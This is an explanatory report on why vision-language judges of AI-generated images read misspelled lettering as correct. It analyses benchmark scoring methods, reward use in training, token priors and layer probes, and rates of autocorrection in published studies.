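# Vision-language judges that read misspelled or garbled text in generated images as correct

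## How text in generated images is checked and rewarded

A text-to-image generator produces a picture from a written description, called a prompt. Many prompts include words that must appear in the picture, such as the name on a shop sign or the prices on a menu. Nobody can check millions of pictures by eye, so developers usually have another AI system check whether the generator drew those words correctly, often a vision-language model (VLM), which is a language model that also takes images as input and answers in text. A model that scores or compares generated images is called a judge. VLMs used as judges are prone to reading misspelled words as correct. Given a picture of a sign that reads COEFEE, a VLM may report COFFEE, and the misspelled sign gets full marks. Researchers publish judges' scores as measures of quality, and developers also train generators on them, so a misreading can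 affect what later generators draw.

### What the generator has to draw

The requested text is the exact wording that a prompt asks for. OpenAI's *GPT-Image-2.6 prompting guide* advises users to put this text in quotation marks, describe its position and typography, and spell out unusual words or brand names letter by letter. One sample prompt asks for a streetwear advertisement in which the tagline "Yours to Create." appears exactly once, with no extra text. The guide also tells users to check the spelling in the result. According to OpenAI's *Introducing Images 2.6* (2026), people now make 4 billion images a week with the company's tools, though many of those contain no text.

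Benchmark tasks are harder than rendering a tagline. *UltraText Bench* (2026) has 432 prompts, half in English and half in Chinese, each with four to twelve separate pieces of text. One of the easier prompts describes a bakery front with a carved shop name, a tagline on a plank below it, a chalkboard menu and opening hours on a small brass plate, which together contain 423 characters. The longest prompt requires 5,230 characters. *TextCanvasBench* (Zhaoqianqian, Li and colleagues, 2026) has 1,600 tasks derived from real posters, slides, app screens and similar sources, with a median of 240 characters and a maximum of 8,423. In both benchmarks, the prompt supplies all the text, so the generator only has to copy it.

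### Why early generators misspelled

The image generators of 2022 could not reliably copy text from a prompt into an image. *Character-Aware Models Improve Visual Text Rendering* (Liu, Garrette and colleagues, 2022) traced much of the trouble to the text encoder, which turns the prompt into numbers for the part that makes the picture. The encoders in Stable Diffusion, DALL·E 2 and Imagen all worked on subword tokens, so a common word became a single ID number that did not encode its letters. The paper calls such encoders "character-blind".

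The WikiSpell test measures how well a language model spells. The model receives a word and must return it with a space between the letters. T5-XXL, whose encoder is used in Imagen, did this correctly for only 66% of the most common English words with its encoder frozen. It did slightly better on less common words because the tokeniser breaks them into smaller pieces, while 87% of the most common words were single tokens. ByT5, which takes in raw bytes and so has direct access to characters, reached 98% at a similar size. Among the models without direct access to characters, only the largest version of PaLM, with 540 billion parameters, spelled nearly perfectly.

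Liu and colleagues then trained five image generators using the same procedure but different encoders, and asked them for signs bearing a single word. The character-aware generators did far better, beating rival systems by more than 30 percentage points on rare words. However, generators with a purely character-level encoder followed prompts less well when no lettering was involved, so the researchers combined both kinds of encoder.

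### The kinds of defect

Some errors in image text are harder to notice than others, and a checking method that catches one kind may be useless against another.

A near-miss spelling has legible, well-formed letters that almost spell the requested word, like COEFEE for COFFEE. Such an error can also change a fact. In one image that Zhaoqianqian and colleagues reproduce, ByteDance's image generator Seedream 5.0 Pro wrote 2 KB where the prompt specified 2 TB of storage.

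Nonsense lettering is legible too, but the characters do not form anything meaningful. The *Qwen-Image-2.0 Technical Report* (2026) describes a mild case from a rival system, Seedream 5.0 Lite, which drew a time as "12-8M". The same picture is also an example of missing text, because it lacked the word DAILY, which the prompt had asked for. The opposite fault is repetition, where a word appears twice, even if every word is written correctly. OpenAI's "exactly once" guards against that.

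A malformed character has missing, extra or distorted strokes, so it is not a proper letter or character. Liu and colleagues point to a 2022 Imagen picture in which the "ff" of "coffee" is misshapen. Chinese offers many more chances for such errors because it has over 8,000 characters, by the count in *TextPecker* (Zhu, Liu and colleagues, 2026), and each is a two-dimensional arrangement of strokes. Malformed characters are a problem for any check that begins with a transcription, because a transcript is made of ordinary characters and cannot reproduce the malformed shape.

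### Three ways of checking

One method, informed judgement, gives a VLM the picture together with the requested text and asks for a verdict. In *UltraText Bench* the judge is Q-Judger, a VLM developed from professional human ratings of generated images. It receives all the requested strings with their intended positions and returns six marks out of 100, including text accuracy, completeness and readability. The average of accuracy and completeness, which the benchmark calls fidelity, makes up 60% of the overall score. Q-Judger's instructions contain no explicit rule for counting characters, and its output includes no transcript, so researchers cannot check which letters it read in a word.

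*TextAlign* (Cui, Yang and colleagues, 2026) asks a VLM eight yes-or-no questions about each image. Two concern the whole image (is there no readable text, are any characters badly misshapen), three ask about dropped, added or replaced words, and three ask about dropped, added or replaced characters. The score is the share of questions on which the VLM reports no defect. If an image shows COEFEE instead of COFFEE, the VLM should report a defect only on the question about replaced characters, for a score of 7/8, or 0.875, but the image scores 1 if the VLM misses the wrong letter.

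In the second method, a VLM transcribes the text in the picture, and an ordinary program compares the transcript with the requested text. LongText-Bench, a widely used test of longer passages, works this way. The transcription is called blind when the VLM does not receive the requested text. Anyone can later check the saved transcript against the picture.

The third method keeps the comparison program but replaces the VLM with an OCR engine, a system built only to detect and recognise printed characters. Liu and colleagues used Google's Cloud Vision to read their single-word signs. They ignored capitalisation, joined text that ran over several lines, and kept only the topmost piece of text if the engine found more than one. CVTG-2K, a benchmark of pictures with several pieces of text, also runs OCR first, then matches the recognised words to the requested ones.

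With either kind of transcription, a program compares the text by simple arithmetic, so a wrong score comes from a misreading or a badly chosen formula. In informed judgement, the VLM does both the reading and the comparing, so these sources of error can't be separated. *UltraText Bench* repeats a warning from earlier work that transcription can fail in two ways: an OCR engine can introduce recognition errors, and a VLM can silently correct characters that are wrong in the image, which is called autocorrection.

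### Edit distance and the string score

The usual way to compare a transcript with the requested text is edit distance, the smallest number of character insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one string into the other. Dividing it by the length of the requested text and subtracting the result from one gives the string score:

string score = 1 − (edit distance ÷ length of the requested text)

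Suppose the prompt specifies the word COFFEE and the generator draws COEFEE. A literal reading of the image differs from the requested word by one letter, so the edit distance is 1. Since the requested word has six letters, the score is 1 − 1/6, or 0.83. If the reader reports COFFEE instead, the edit distance is 0 and the same image scores 1.0.

Missing words also lower the score. If the requested text is FRESH COFFEE but the image shows only COFFEE, six of the twelve characters are missing, counting the space, and the score is 0.5. Repeated words can lower it further. If the request is COFFEE and the image shows COFFEE COFFEE, the extra word and space add seven characters to a six-letter request, so the score is negative unless the program sets a minimum of zero.

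The penalty for a wrong character shrinks as the requested text gets longer. Writing KB for TB lowers the score by 0.25 when the requested text is just "2 TB", but by only about 0.004 on a poster with 240 characters, even though the error misinforms the customer just as badly. A malformed character incurs no penalty if the reader outputs the intended letter, and counts as one edit if the reader outputs a different letter or leaves a gap.

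### How well generators draw text in 2026

By 2026 the leading generators draw short text well, but it is still unclear how well they draw large amounts of it. The best documented of them is GPT-Image-2, whose current version is dated 21 April 2026 on OpenAI's *GPT-Image-2* model page. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Images 2.5* (2026) announced a successor on 8 September, and Images 2.6 followed on 4 November.

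Several groups have scored GPT-Image-2 by different methods. *HiDream-O1-Image* (2026), the report on a competing generator, gives GPT-Image-2's results on LongText-Bench and CVTG-2K. *WeGenBench* (2026) gives separate scores for precision, which falls when an image contains typos or unrequested text, and recall, which falls when requested text is missing.

| Test | Method of checking | GPT-Image-2 |
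|---|---|---|
| *UltraText Bench* | VLM verdict with the requested text in view | 99.23 out of 100 for fidelity |
| LongText-Bench, in *HiDream-O1-Image* | VLM transcript, then string comparison | 0.96 out of 1 (English) |
| CVTG-2K, in *HiDream-O1-Image* | OCR transcript, then word matching | 0.90 out of 1 |
| Zhaoqianqian and colleagues | VLM transcript, then comparison with the full text | 70.83 out of 100 (English prompts) |
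| *WeGenBench* | Character-level comparison | precision 0.52, recall 0.85 |

The prompts differ from test to test, so the spread does not show how much any judge overrates. Still, it is odd that a generator scores almost perfectly on *UltraText Bench*, whose hardest English prompts average almost 2,400 characters, but nearly 30 points lower on a benchmark where half the tasks need 240 characters or fewer. A lenient judge may be part of the reason. *UltraText Bench* shows an image of computer code that Q-Judger gave maximum ratings even though the small characters were degraded. It also shows an error in the other direction, where a chat screen received a zero for accuracy although the relevant text was plainly visible.

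However, the score of 70.83 probably makes the generator look worse than it is. Zhaoqianqian and colleagues gave GPT-Image-2 97.74 for the quality of its characters and 98.99 for conveying the intended meaning. In a separate set of pictures, 189 of 192 key facts were intact. The formula behind the 70.83 penalises extra and repeated text as well as mistakes, and the VLM that made the transcripts presumably misread some of the small print. The low precision on *WeGenBench* is also consistent with a generator that adds unrequested text. This evidence suggests that GPT-Image-2 nearly always gets the important words right, and that most of the remaining defects are in the surrounding text.

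Other generators scored lower on the same full-text measure: Google's Nano Banana Pro got 66.14, and Boogu-Image-0.1-Turbo, the best model with downloadable weights, got 55.62. Qwen-Image, which is used in much of the research on judges, scored only 39.46 despite 84.21 for character quality, so a large share of its errors are well-formed characters in the wrong places or missing text. Some models do particularly badly with long prompts. When Zhaoqianqian and colleagues kept four key facts fixed and lengthened the surrounding text from 256 to 1,024 characters, accuracy on those facts fell by 12.6 points for Seedream 5.0 Pro and 22.9 for Boogu, but hardly changed for GPT-Image-2 or Nano Banana Pro.

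### From score to reward

Developers use the same scores in reinforcement learning, where each output a model produces receives a number (the reward) and training makes high-reward outputs more likely. According to Zhu and colleagues, earlier work on text rendering mostly used the string score described above as the reward, with an OCR engine or a VLM reading the text. Cui and colleagues use their eight-question verdict instead.

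Generators are often trained on these rewards with Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) to improve their spelling. The generator draws several pictures for one prompt, and each picture gets a reward. The training program compares each reward with the group's average and usually scales the difference by how widely the group's rewards vary. It then adjusts the generator to make above-average pictures more likely and below-average ones less likely, while a penalty keeps the generator close to the model it started from. Because rewards are compared only within the group, a picture with the word COFFEE gains over one with COEFEE only if the reader's output differs for the two. Many current generators turn their starting noise into a picture by a fixed calculation, so Zhu and colleagues train them with Flow-GRPO, a variant that adds randomness along the way.

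## Why a vision-language model reports the likely word

A VLM can misread COEFEE as COFFEE because it has no separate step for recognising letters. It generates a transcript as it generates any other text, by selecting one probable piece after another, and the picture is only one influence on which pieces are probable.

### From image patches to output tokens

Most VLMs share a simple design, which Liu, Shu and colleagues (2025) describe in *When Semantics Mislead Vision*. A visual encoder turns small patches of the picture into lists of numbers, and a projector converts those lists into the format that the language model uses for words. The language model receives these visual tokens along with the tokens of the user's question, and calculates a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The software picks a token, often the most probable one, adds it to the sequence and runs the model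 again for the next token.

Each probability therefore depends on the visual tokens, the question and the output so far. If a VLM has already transcribed FRESHLY GROUND from a café sign, COFFEE is a likely next word whatever the sign's next letters are. This effect comes from the language prior, the probability a model assigns to a string before taking the image into account. Tokenisation can add to it. A common word is often a single token, so the model can produce it in one step, whereas a misspelling usually takes several tokens, each of which must be chosen over more familiar alternatives.

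Information about the letters has to travel from the visual tokens to the point where the model produces its output, through a stack of layers. Each layer contains attention heads, which bring in information from other positions in the sequence, and a feed-forward network (FFN), which transforms the information at each position. *How Do Large Vision-Language Models See Text in Image?* (2025) proposed that certain heads specialise in reading text in images and work independently of the heads that copy words from a written prompt. Huangfu, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *From Retrieval to Recognition*, found a large overlap instead. In Qwen2-VL-2B, 13 of the 20 heads most active in transcribing plain text from images were also among the 20 most active in copying from written text. Switching off the top 20 copying heads raised the model's error rate (edit distance divided by length) on images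 of text from 0.11 to 0.62.

The same researchers found that the shared heads carry the identity of individual characters. They made 184 pairs of text images that differed in one character, then ran the model on one image while replacing the information these heads took from that character's patches with the corresponding information from the other image. On average, the swap multiplied the odds in favour of the other image's character by about 88. The same swap in randomly chosen heads only about doubled the odds, and swapping information from unrelated patches had no effect. But an 88-fold change was not enough to alter the model's output, so much of its preference for the original character must come by other routes.

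*Where Vision Becomes Text* (2026) locates the main bottleneck for text in images at layer 17 in the 4B and 8B versions of Qwen3-VL, a little under halfway through the network. The position depends on the model's design. In models such as InternVL, which feed in visual information at a single stage, the bottleneck is concentrated in early layers, according to a summary of this line of research in *Don't Look at the Numbers* (2026).

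### Evidence and expectation as odds

Suppose that a VLM has only two candidate readings for a sign, COEFEE and COFFEE. Its preference between them is the product of two factors:

posterior odds = evidence odds × prior odds

The prior odds are the ratio of the two probabilities when the model receives the question without the picture. The posterior odds are the same ratio when the model also receives the picture. The evidence odds are the factor by which the picture changes the ratio. With these definitions, the equation holds for any VLM, whether or not the model reasons about probabilities.

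The numbers in this example are invented. The sign clearly shows COEFEE, and the picture favours that reading by 5,000 to 1. The language prior favours COFFEE by 1,000 to 1, because COFFEE is a common word and COEFEE is not a word. If the question mentions COFFEE, as it does in informed judgement, the prior rises to 10,000 to 1.

| Question (invented example) | Evidence odds, COEFEE to COFFEE | Prior odds, COEFEE to COFFEE | Posterior odds, COEFEE to COFFEE |
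|---|---|---|---|
| "What does the sign say?" | 5,000 to 1 | 1 to 1,000 | 5 to 1 |
| "Does the sign say COFFEE?" | 5,000 to 1 | 1 to 10,000 | 1 to 2 |

The picture is the same in both cases, but the literal reading is the more probable one in the first case and the less probable one in the second. Both results can occur with a sharp image, since evidence of 5,000 to 1 is strong. If the software always picks the most probable reading, the model will report COEFEE every time in the first case and COFFEE every time in the second, so asking again will not expose the mistake in the second case. If the software samples in proportion to the probabilities, the model will report COFFEE one time in six in the first case and two times in three in the second.

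The example is simplified. A real VLM chooses token by token among many candidates, and the wording of the question may change how the model processes the picture. If it does, the evidence odds would not stay fixed at 5,000 to 1. Experiments on judges are needed to measure how much having the requested text matters in practice.

### Weak pictures and strong priors

Researchers can measure these factors in models that expose their probabilities. Karamolegkou, Angleraud and colleagues (2026), in *Reading or Guessing?*, define the image gain of a token as the amount the picture adds to its log-probability:

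image gain = log p(token | image, prompt) − log p(token | prompt)

If COEFEE and COFFEE were single tokens, the gain for COEFEE minus the gain for COFFEE would be the logarithm of the evidence odds. Karamolegkou and colleagues measured the gain only for the tokens that the models produced when transcribing printed Ancient Greek and Arabic books. They then looked at cases where a model had replaced a word with a different one in the same script.

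In Greek, the median gain for these wrong words was 0.17 in olmOCR-2-7B, a VLM specialised for transcription. If the logarithms are natural, the picture made the wrong token only about 1.2 times as probable as without it, as one would expect if the language prior had supplied the word. In the general-purpose Qwen3-VL-8B, the median was 1.97, so the picture made the wrong token about seven times as probable. That looks more like misperception, where the visual tokens point to the wrong word. A plausible wrong word in a transcript therefore doesn't prove that the model ignored the image. The difference between the two models did not hold in Arabic, where whole-word errors had a lower median gain than smaller misreadings in all the models the researchers analysed.

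If the odds account is right, the prior should also decide more cases when the visual evidence is weak. Liang, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Visual Merit or Linguistic Crutch?*, tested this with DeepSeek-OCR, which can compress a page into as few as 64 visual tokens. They replaced key words on clean pages with absurd ones, such as "Squeaker" for "Speaker". Across three modes, ordered from fewest visual tokens to most, average precision fell by about 11, less than 4 and less than 1 percentage points. The researchers also swapped letters within words, and in one case the model returned "already" for "ayreadl".

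A model's prior reflects its training data, which may not match the image. *When Low CER is Not Enough* (2026), a study of historical documents from Uruguay, gives examples where the OCR model Surya read unclear print as English words, although the documents were in Spanish.

### A score for the linguistic prior

In September 2026, Fang, Chen and colleagues, in *When Words Speak Louder Than Images* (2026), published a way to score the prior on its own. They gave VLMs a photograph and a caption with one word missing. In their main example, the caption is about women playing something on a beach. The text alone suggests volleyball, but in the photograph the women are playing soccer while some men play volleyball. The score compares two probabilities that the model assigns without the photograph:

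linguistic prior = P(text-only guess) ÷ [P(text-only guess) + P(correct word)]

A score of 0.99 means that the model favours its guess over the correct word by 99 to 1. The prior of 1,000 to 1 in the invented example would score about 0.999, and a prior of 10,000 to 1 would score about 0.9999. Near the top of the scale, tiny differences in the score therefore represent large differences in how much visual evidence the model needs to overcome the prior.

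Across 2,839 captions, all five models tested, from the Gemma 3, Qwen2.5-VL and LLaVA-OneVision 1.5 families, made more wrong completions when the prior was stronger. The models also answered yes-or-no questions about each photograph, such as whether the women were playing soccer and whether they were playing volleyball. Even when a model answered all of these correctly, it sometimes filled the gap in the caption with the wrong word. A VLM can therefore have the right visual information and still produce the likelier word.

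A strong prior makes an error more likely, but the completion usually still fits the picture. When a model had answered all the yes-or-no questions correctly, its completions were 1.8 to 7.8 percentage points less accurate if the prior score was 0.99 or more. The largest gap is based on few cases. LLaVA-OneVision 1.5 4B made one error in 43 cases with lower scores and about ten in 99 cases with higher scores. Every model still got about 90% or more of the completions right at the higher scores, although the researchers also accepted other words that fitted the picture.

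Fang and colleagues also reworded captions to weaken the prior without changing what the captions described. For example, they changed "holding up to" to "holding in front of" in a caption about a woman holding a mushroom near a girl. Such changes could alter the model's answer. The researchers selected these pairs to show that the effect exists, so the pairs do not indicate how common it is. The new wording may also have had other effects. None of the tests involved misspelled lettering, where the misspelling and the correct word look far more alike than soccer and volleyball do.

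### A layer-by-layer probe of Qwen3-VL-4B

*Do VLMs Read or Rewrite?* (Lee, Ak and colleagues, July 2026) provides the most direct look inside a VLM as it corrects spelling. The paper compares the error rates of 15 systems on FaithC4, its benchmark of clearly printed pages with deliberate errors, but probes only Qwen3-VL-4B. The researchers picked one word at random from each of 500 English pages, highlighted it in yellow and asked the model which word was highlighted. Each page came in four versions: one with the original word, one with its letters scrambled ("sdanartd" for "standard"), one with similar-looking letters substituted ("stsndord") and one with random letters ("xkpmewqi").

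The researchers took two measurements at every fourth layer and at the last layer, layer 35 (counting from 0). The first was the similarity between the FFN's outputs for the original and altered pages at the last position before the answer, where a value of 1 means that the two outputs point in the same direction. The second was how much the model attended to the highlighted word's patches as it produced the first token of its answer. The table gives this as the ratio of the altered word's attention to the original's, so a value above 1 means that the altered word received more.

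| Layer | Similarity: scrambled | Similarity: look-alike letters | Similarity: random letters | Attention ratio: scrambled | Attention ratio: look-alike letters | Attention ratio: random letters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.9998 | 0.9998 | 0.9995 | 2.14 | 1.69 | 1.28 |
| 12 | 0.9998 | 0.9997 | 0.9994 | 0.79 | 0.47 | 0.45 |
| 20 | 0.9838 | 0.9801 | 0.9776 | 1.14 | 0.91 | 0.71 |
| 32 | 0.8824 | 0.8488 | 0.7933 | 1.93 | 1.68 | 1.13 |
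| 35 | 0.6019 | 0.4685 | 0.3208 | 1.39 | 1.24 | 1.13 |

Up to layer 12, the alteration makes almost no difference at the position where the answer begins. The outputs start to separate around layer 16, close to the bottleneck that *Where Vision Becomes Text* identifies at layer 17. By the last layer, the outputs differ most for random letters and least for scrambled letters.

The model restored the original word in 4.9% of scrambled cases, 6.0% of look-alike-letter cases and none of the random-letter cases. It copied the altered word exactly in 69.2%, 62.8% and 76.2% respectively, and most of its other answers were within two edits of the printed text. The zero for random letters fits the odds account because "xkpmewqi" differs from "standard" in every position, so nothing in the picture supports the original word, however common that word is.

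About 4% of answers for altered pages had nothing to do with the highlighted word. Most were prominent words from elsewhere on the page, such as "innovation" instead of "Leonardo" in an article about innovation. Lee and colleagues think these errors occurred because the alteration left the model unable to recover the original word. However, the model also gave unrelated answers for 2.8% of unaltered words, so it may often have failed to find the highlighted word.

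### What the 20 rewritten words can support

Lee and colleagues conclude that the model rewrites a word when the alteration barely changes the model's internal representation of it. They base this on dividing the scrambled words into four equal groups by similarity at layer 35. The last column here is recalculated from their counts, using groups of about 102 words.

| Group | Similarity at layer 35 | Attention to the word | Words rewritten | Share of group |
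|---|---|---|---|---|
| Least similar | 0.341 | 0.00012 | 0 | 0% |
| Second | 0.454 | 0.00012 | 0 | 0% |
| Third | 0.548 | 0.00011 | 1 | about 1% |
| Most similar | 0.730 | 0.00009 | 19 | about 19% |

The paper gives a rewrite rate of 4.66% for the most similar group. That figure appears to be the group's 19 rewrites divided by all 409 scrambled words, the total in the paper's breakdown by word length. The rate within the group is about four times higher, and the group contains 19 of the 20 rewrites, so similarity is more strongly associated with rewriting than the printed figure suggests. Even in this group, the model left four out of five words uncorrected.

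The similarity is also a doubtful explanation for the rewriting. The researchers measured it at layer 35, the model's last layer, at the position that produces the first token of the answer. If the model is about to answer "problem" for both "problem" and "prbolem", its state at that point has to be similar in the two runs. The high similarity may therefore only reflect the answer the model is about to give. Sorting the words by similarity at an earlier layer, such as layer 20, would better test what leads to that answer.

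The reported effect of word length depends on the same 20 cases. The percentages correspond to 5 rewrites among 66 four-letter words, 6 among 72 five-letter words, 7 among 70 six-letter words, 2 among 63 seven-letter words and none among 138 longer words. Lee and colleagues describe this as a sharp cutoff between seven and eight letters. Short words were clearly rewritten more often, but the cutoff is uncertain. If seven-letter and longer words had the same underlying rate, both rewrites would still fall among the seven-letter words about one time in ten. Zero out of 138 is also compatible with a true rate of up to about 2%.

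A gradual decline would make sense, because scrambling a longer word usually moves more letters, which gives the model more evidence against the original word. In an example from *When Low CER is Not Enough*, Qwen 3.6 corrected the misspelling "avejas" in a Spanish document but kept the much longer "permamentes". This fits the pattern, though it is only one pair of words.

### Whether attention to the letters prevents the error

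Lee and colleagues also conclude that attention does not determine whether the model rewrites a word. Scrambled words received more attention than the originals in most of the layers measured, but the model still rewrote some of them. A year earlier, Liu, Shu and colleagues reached a seemingly opposite conclusion in the paper that introduced TextHalu-Bench, which tests how VLMs read text such as isolated numbers, incomplete words and rare strings. They found that layers with more attention on the text were less biased towards the wrong reading.

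Their analysis starts from images that a model has misread, as when a VLM reports MOTEL for a sign altered to MMOTEL. They find the first wrong token in the answer and the correct token that should have been there, then apply the model's output step to each layer in turn, as though that layer were the last. This gives every layer a hallucination score:

hallucination score = P(wrong token) ÷ [P(wrong token) + P(correct token)]

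The formula has the same form as the linguistic-prior score, except that the model is given the image. For each layer, the researchers also calculated the share of attention among image patches that went to patches containing text. Across layers, the two quantities had a strong negative rank correlation, ranging by dataset from −0.72 to −0.78 for Mini-Monkey and from −0.68 to −0.80 for Qwen2.5-VL.

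The two papers measured different things, so both results can be true:

| | Liu, Shu and colleagues | Lee and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| What they compare | Layers within the same misread image | Different words in the same model |
| Where the attention comes from | All image patches | The step that produces the first answer token |
| Where the attention goes | Patches containing the text | Patches of the highlighted word |
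| Outcome | Each layer's leaning towards the wrong token | Whether the final answer is the original word |
| Cases | Misread images only | All scrambled words, of which 20 were rewritten |

A correlation across layers does not show that a word with more attention is more likely to be read correctly, since it can arise because attention and token preferences both change with depth. Lee and colleagues' comparison between words addresses that question more directly, but 20 rewrites are too few to rule out a modest effect. The group with nearly all the rewrites received the least attention, 0.00009 compared with 0.00012 in the two least similar groups, as Liu, Shu and colleagues would predict. Word length could explain this difference, since short words cover fewer patches.

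Liu, Shu and colleagues suspect that the link is causal, but one of their experiments gives little support for that. They mixed a small amount of the most text-focused layer's output into the final layer of Qwen2.5-VL-3B, which raised its TextHalu-Bench score from 48.3 to 53.8. Mixing in a random layer instead raised the score to 53.1, so most of the improvement did not depend on choosing a layer that attends to the text. An attention map centred on the misspelled letters is therefore weak evidence that a judge will report them as drawn.

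## How often models correct what they transcribe

On clean English print, a typical VLM transcribing blind restores about 1% of misspelled words to their correct spelling. This estimate comes from FaithC4, a benchmark Lee and colleagues published in July 2026, although their wording suggests a much higher rate. Tests with harder images or handwriting give higher figures, but most also count other kinds of error.

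### How FaithC4 works

Lee and colleagues made 1,455 single-page documents from web text, 500 in English, 500 in Chinese and 455 in Korean. They altered about 5% of the characters on each page before printing it in 9-point type, so the wrong letters were as sharp as the right ones. Each version of a page used one of the three alterations from the layer-by-layer probe (scrambled, look-alike or random letters). They altered only words of at least four characters. In Chinese, which has no spaces between words, they altered blocks of four characters and left out scrambling.

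Fifteen systems transcribed the altered pages and the originals. The general-purpose VLMs received a plain request to extract all the text, with no mention of misspellings. The main measure is the word error rate:

word error rate = (wrong words + missing words + added words) ÷ words on the page

Transcriptions are scored against the altered page, so turning "sdanartd" back into "standard" counts as an error. The table shows results for eight of the systems on English pages.

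| System | Type | Error rate on original pages | Rise: scrambled | Rise: look-alike letters | Rise: random letters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3-Flash | General VLM | 0.34% | 0.13 | 0.23 | −0.01 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | General VLM | 0.40% | 1.94 | 1.98 | 0.59 |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | General VLM | 0.30% | 3.31 | 3.04 | 1.33 |
| InternVL3.5-4B | General VLM | 1.38% | 6.90 | 6.77 | 3.21 |
| MinerU2.5-Pro | OCR-specialised VLM | 0.16% | 0.61 | 0.84 | 0.10 |
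| olmOCR-2-7B | OCR-specialised VLM | 0.25% | 3.42 | 2.48 | 0.76 |
| Tesseract | OCR engine | 0.31% | 0.17 | 0.72 | 0.20 |
| docTR | OCR engine | 0.55% | 0.12 | 0.45 | 0.11 |

*Rises are in percentage points.*

The two OCR engines were barely affected, and InternVL3.5-4B was affected most. Gemini-3-Flash did about as well as the OCR engines, so a VLM can copy misspelled text accurately. The OCR-specialised VLMs ranged from nearly as steady as an OCR engine to slightly worse than Qwen3-VL-4B. The rises were smaller for random letters partly because fewer words were altered. Random replacement changes every letter of a word, so the researchers reached the 5% target by altering 4.1% of words, compared with 7.3% for scrambling and 7.7% for look-alike letters.

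Larger models were not consistently better. In a separate comparison of Qwen3-VL models, scrambling raised the error rate by 1.04 points at 2 billion parameters, 2.04 at 4 billion, 1.52 at 8 billion and 1.88 at 30 billion. The main results give an increase of 3.31 points for the same 4-billion-parameter model and the same type of alteration, so differences of about a point between systems may mean little.

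### Chinese and Korean pages

Lee and colleagues conclude that OCR engines are the most robust group in all three languages, followed by OCR-specialised VLMs and then general VLMs. Their results support this ranking only for English. In Chinese, where they counted wrong characters instead of wrong words, Qwen3-VL-4B made slightly fewer errors on altered pages than on the originals. Tesseract's error rate rose by 0.32 points with look-alike characters and 0.70 with random ones. The largest rise was 8.63 points, for Gemma4-E2B, but that model often got stuck repeating text on Chinese pages, so its figures cover only 255 of the 500 documents.

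Korean was harder than English for most systems. GPT-5.4-mini's error rate rose by an average of 4.18 points in Korean and 1.50 in English. With random characters, Tesseract had the largest rise of any system, 3.59 points, and it already got 40% of words wrong on the original Korean pages. An OCR engine whose error rate stays steady on misspelled English may still read another script poorly.

### Most of the extra errors are in unaltered words

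The rise in word error rate is a poor measure of autocorrection because most of it comes from words the researchers didn't alter. On scrambled pages, Qwen3-VL-4B got 3.95% of the altered words wrong, but also 2.93% of the unaltered ones, about seven times its error rate on the original pages. Because unaltered words make up nearly 93% of the page, they account for about nine-tenths of the rise. olmOCR-2-7B's error rate on unaltered words was about nine times its rate on the original pages, while Gemini-3-Flash's hardly increased.

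Skipped lines could explain some of these errors, but probably not most. If Qwen3-VL-4B had left out the extra 3.31% of words, its character-level similarity to the reference should have fallen by about as much. It fell by only 1.02 points, so many of the wrong words must have been partly right.

Lee and colleagues suspect that these errors and the corrections have the same cause, because systems whose errors include more corrections also tend to make more errors on unaltered words. A simpler possibility is that strange words disrupt transcription generally. Results from Karamolegkou and colleagues are consistent with this. They made clean images of Ancient Greek and Arabic text with heavily altered characters and gave them to five VLMs and two OCR engines. The alterations raised the VLMs' median character error rates by 10.6 to 42.5 points and the OCR engines' by 2.5 to 6.1. Shuffling whole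 words without changing their spelling raised the rate by less than 2 points for every system. The researchers caution that the VLMs may have been repairing the text or may just read unfamiliar strings poorly.

### How many altered words the models restored

Lee and colleagues sorted the errors on scrambled English words into four groups to separate corrections from other mistakes. A "rewritten" word matches the original spelling, a "close" one is within two edits of the printed letters, a "moderate" one shares at least half its characters with the printed letters, and a "wrong" one is unrelated to either form. The rewritten share was 31.33% for Qwen3-VL-4B and 58.63% for olmOCR-2-7B.

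The four groups add up to 100% and have no place for words that a system copied correctly, so these percentages are shares of errors, not of all altered words. The researchers themselves write that Qwen3.5-4B "rewrites 27.4% of perturbed words", but its error rate on those words would then be at least 27.4%, and it was 3.00%. Tesseract's percentages also fit this reading. They correspond exactly to 109, 17 and 15 cases out of 141, and 141 errors is plausible for a system that got 0.69% of about 22,000 scrambled words wrong.

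The last column below is an estimate of how often each system restored an altered word, calculated by multiplying the error rate by the rewritten share.

| System | Scrambled words with an error | Share of errors that restored the original | Share of all scrambled words restored |
|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL3.5-4B | 10.40% | 46.37% | 4.8% |
| olmOCR-2-7B | 4.81% | 58.63% | 2.8% |
| Gemma4-E2B | 5.54% | 35.45% | 2.0% |
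| Qwen3-VL-4B | 3.95% | 31.33% | 1.2% |
| LightOnOCR-2-1B | 1.96% | 53.69% | 1.1% |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 3.00% | 27.35% | 0.8% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 3.37% | 23.99% | 0.8% |
| MinerU2.5-Pro | 1.15% | 16.16% | 0.2% |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 3.49% | 1.65% | 0.06% |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 0.60% | 0% | 0% |
| Tesseract | 0.69% | 0% | 0% |

Autocorrection is uncommon on clean print. Qwen3-VL-4B restored about one scrambled word in 80, and even InternVL3.5-4B restored only about one in 20. Corrections explain roughly 0.1 points of the 3.31-point rise in Qwen3-VL-4B's word error rate. These estimates are approximate because the error rates include skipped words, which the four groups may leave out.

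The rate also depends on the task. Qwen3-VL-4B corrected 4.9% of scrambled words in the layer-by-layer probe, where it had to name one highlighted word. That is about four times its rate in full-page transcription. It also copied only 69% of scrambled words exactly in the probe, compared with about 96% on full pages. This may be because the question asks for a "word", which could favour answers that are real words. A judge's questions about a picture could have a similar effect.

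### An earlier version with longer documents

Lee and colleagues had previously run a similar test on 1,706 documents, a mix of scientific papers and text from the software site GitHub. They altered about 12% of the words in the papers and 8% in the GitHub text. They scored the transcripts with F1, which combines the share of transcribed words that are correct with the share of the document's words that the system found. Replacing letters in the papers with look-alikes lowered F1 by 14.2 points for Qwen3-VL-4B, 12.4 for the much larger Qwen3-VL-235B, 1.6 for the OCR-specialised GLM-OCR and 0.2 for Tesseract.

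The breakdown covers only words that a model failed to copy. Among those failures, Qwen3-VL-235B returned the original word for 69% of scrambled words and 80% of words with look-alike letters in the papers. The smaller model's figures were 54% and 64%. The larger model lost less accuracy overall, but a larger share of its failures were correctly spelled words, which are harder for a reader to notice.

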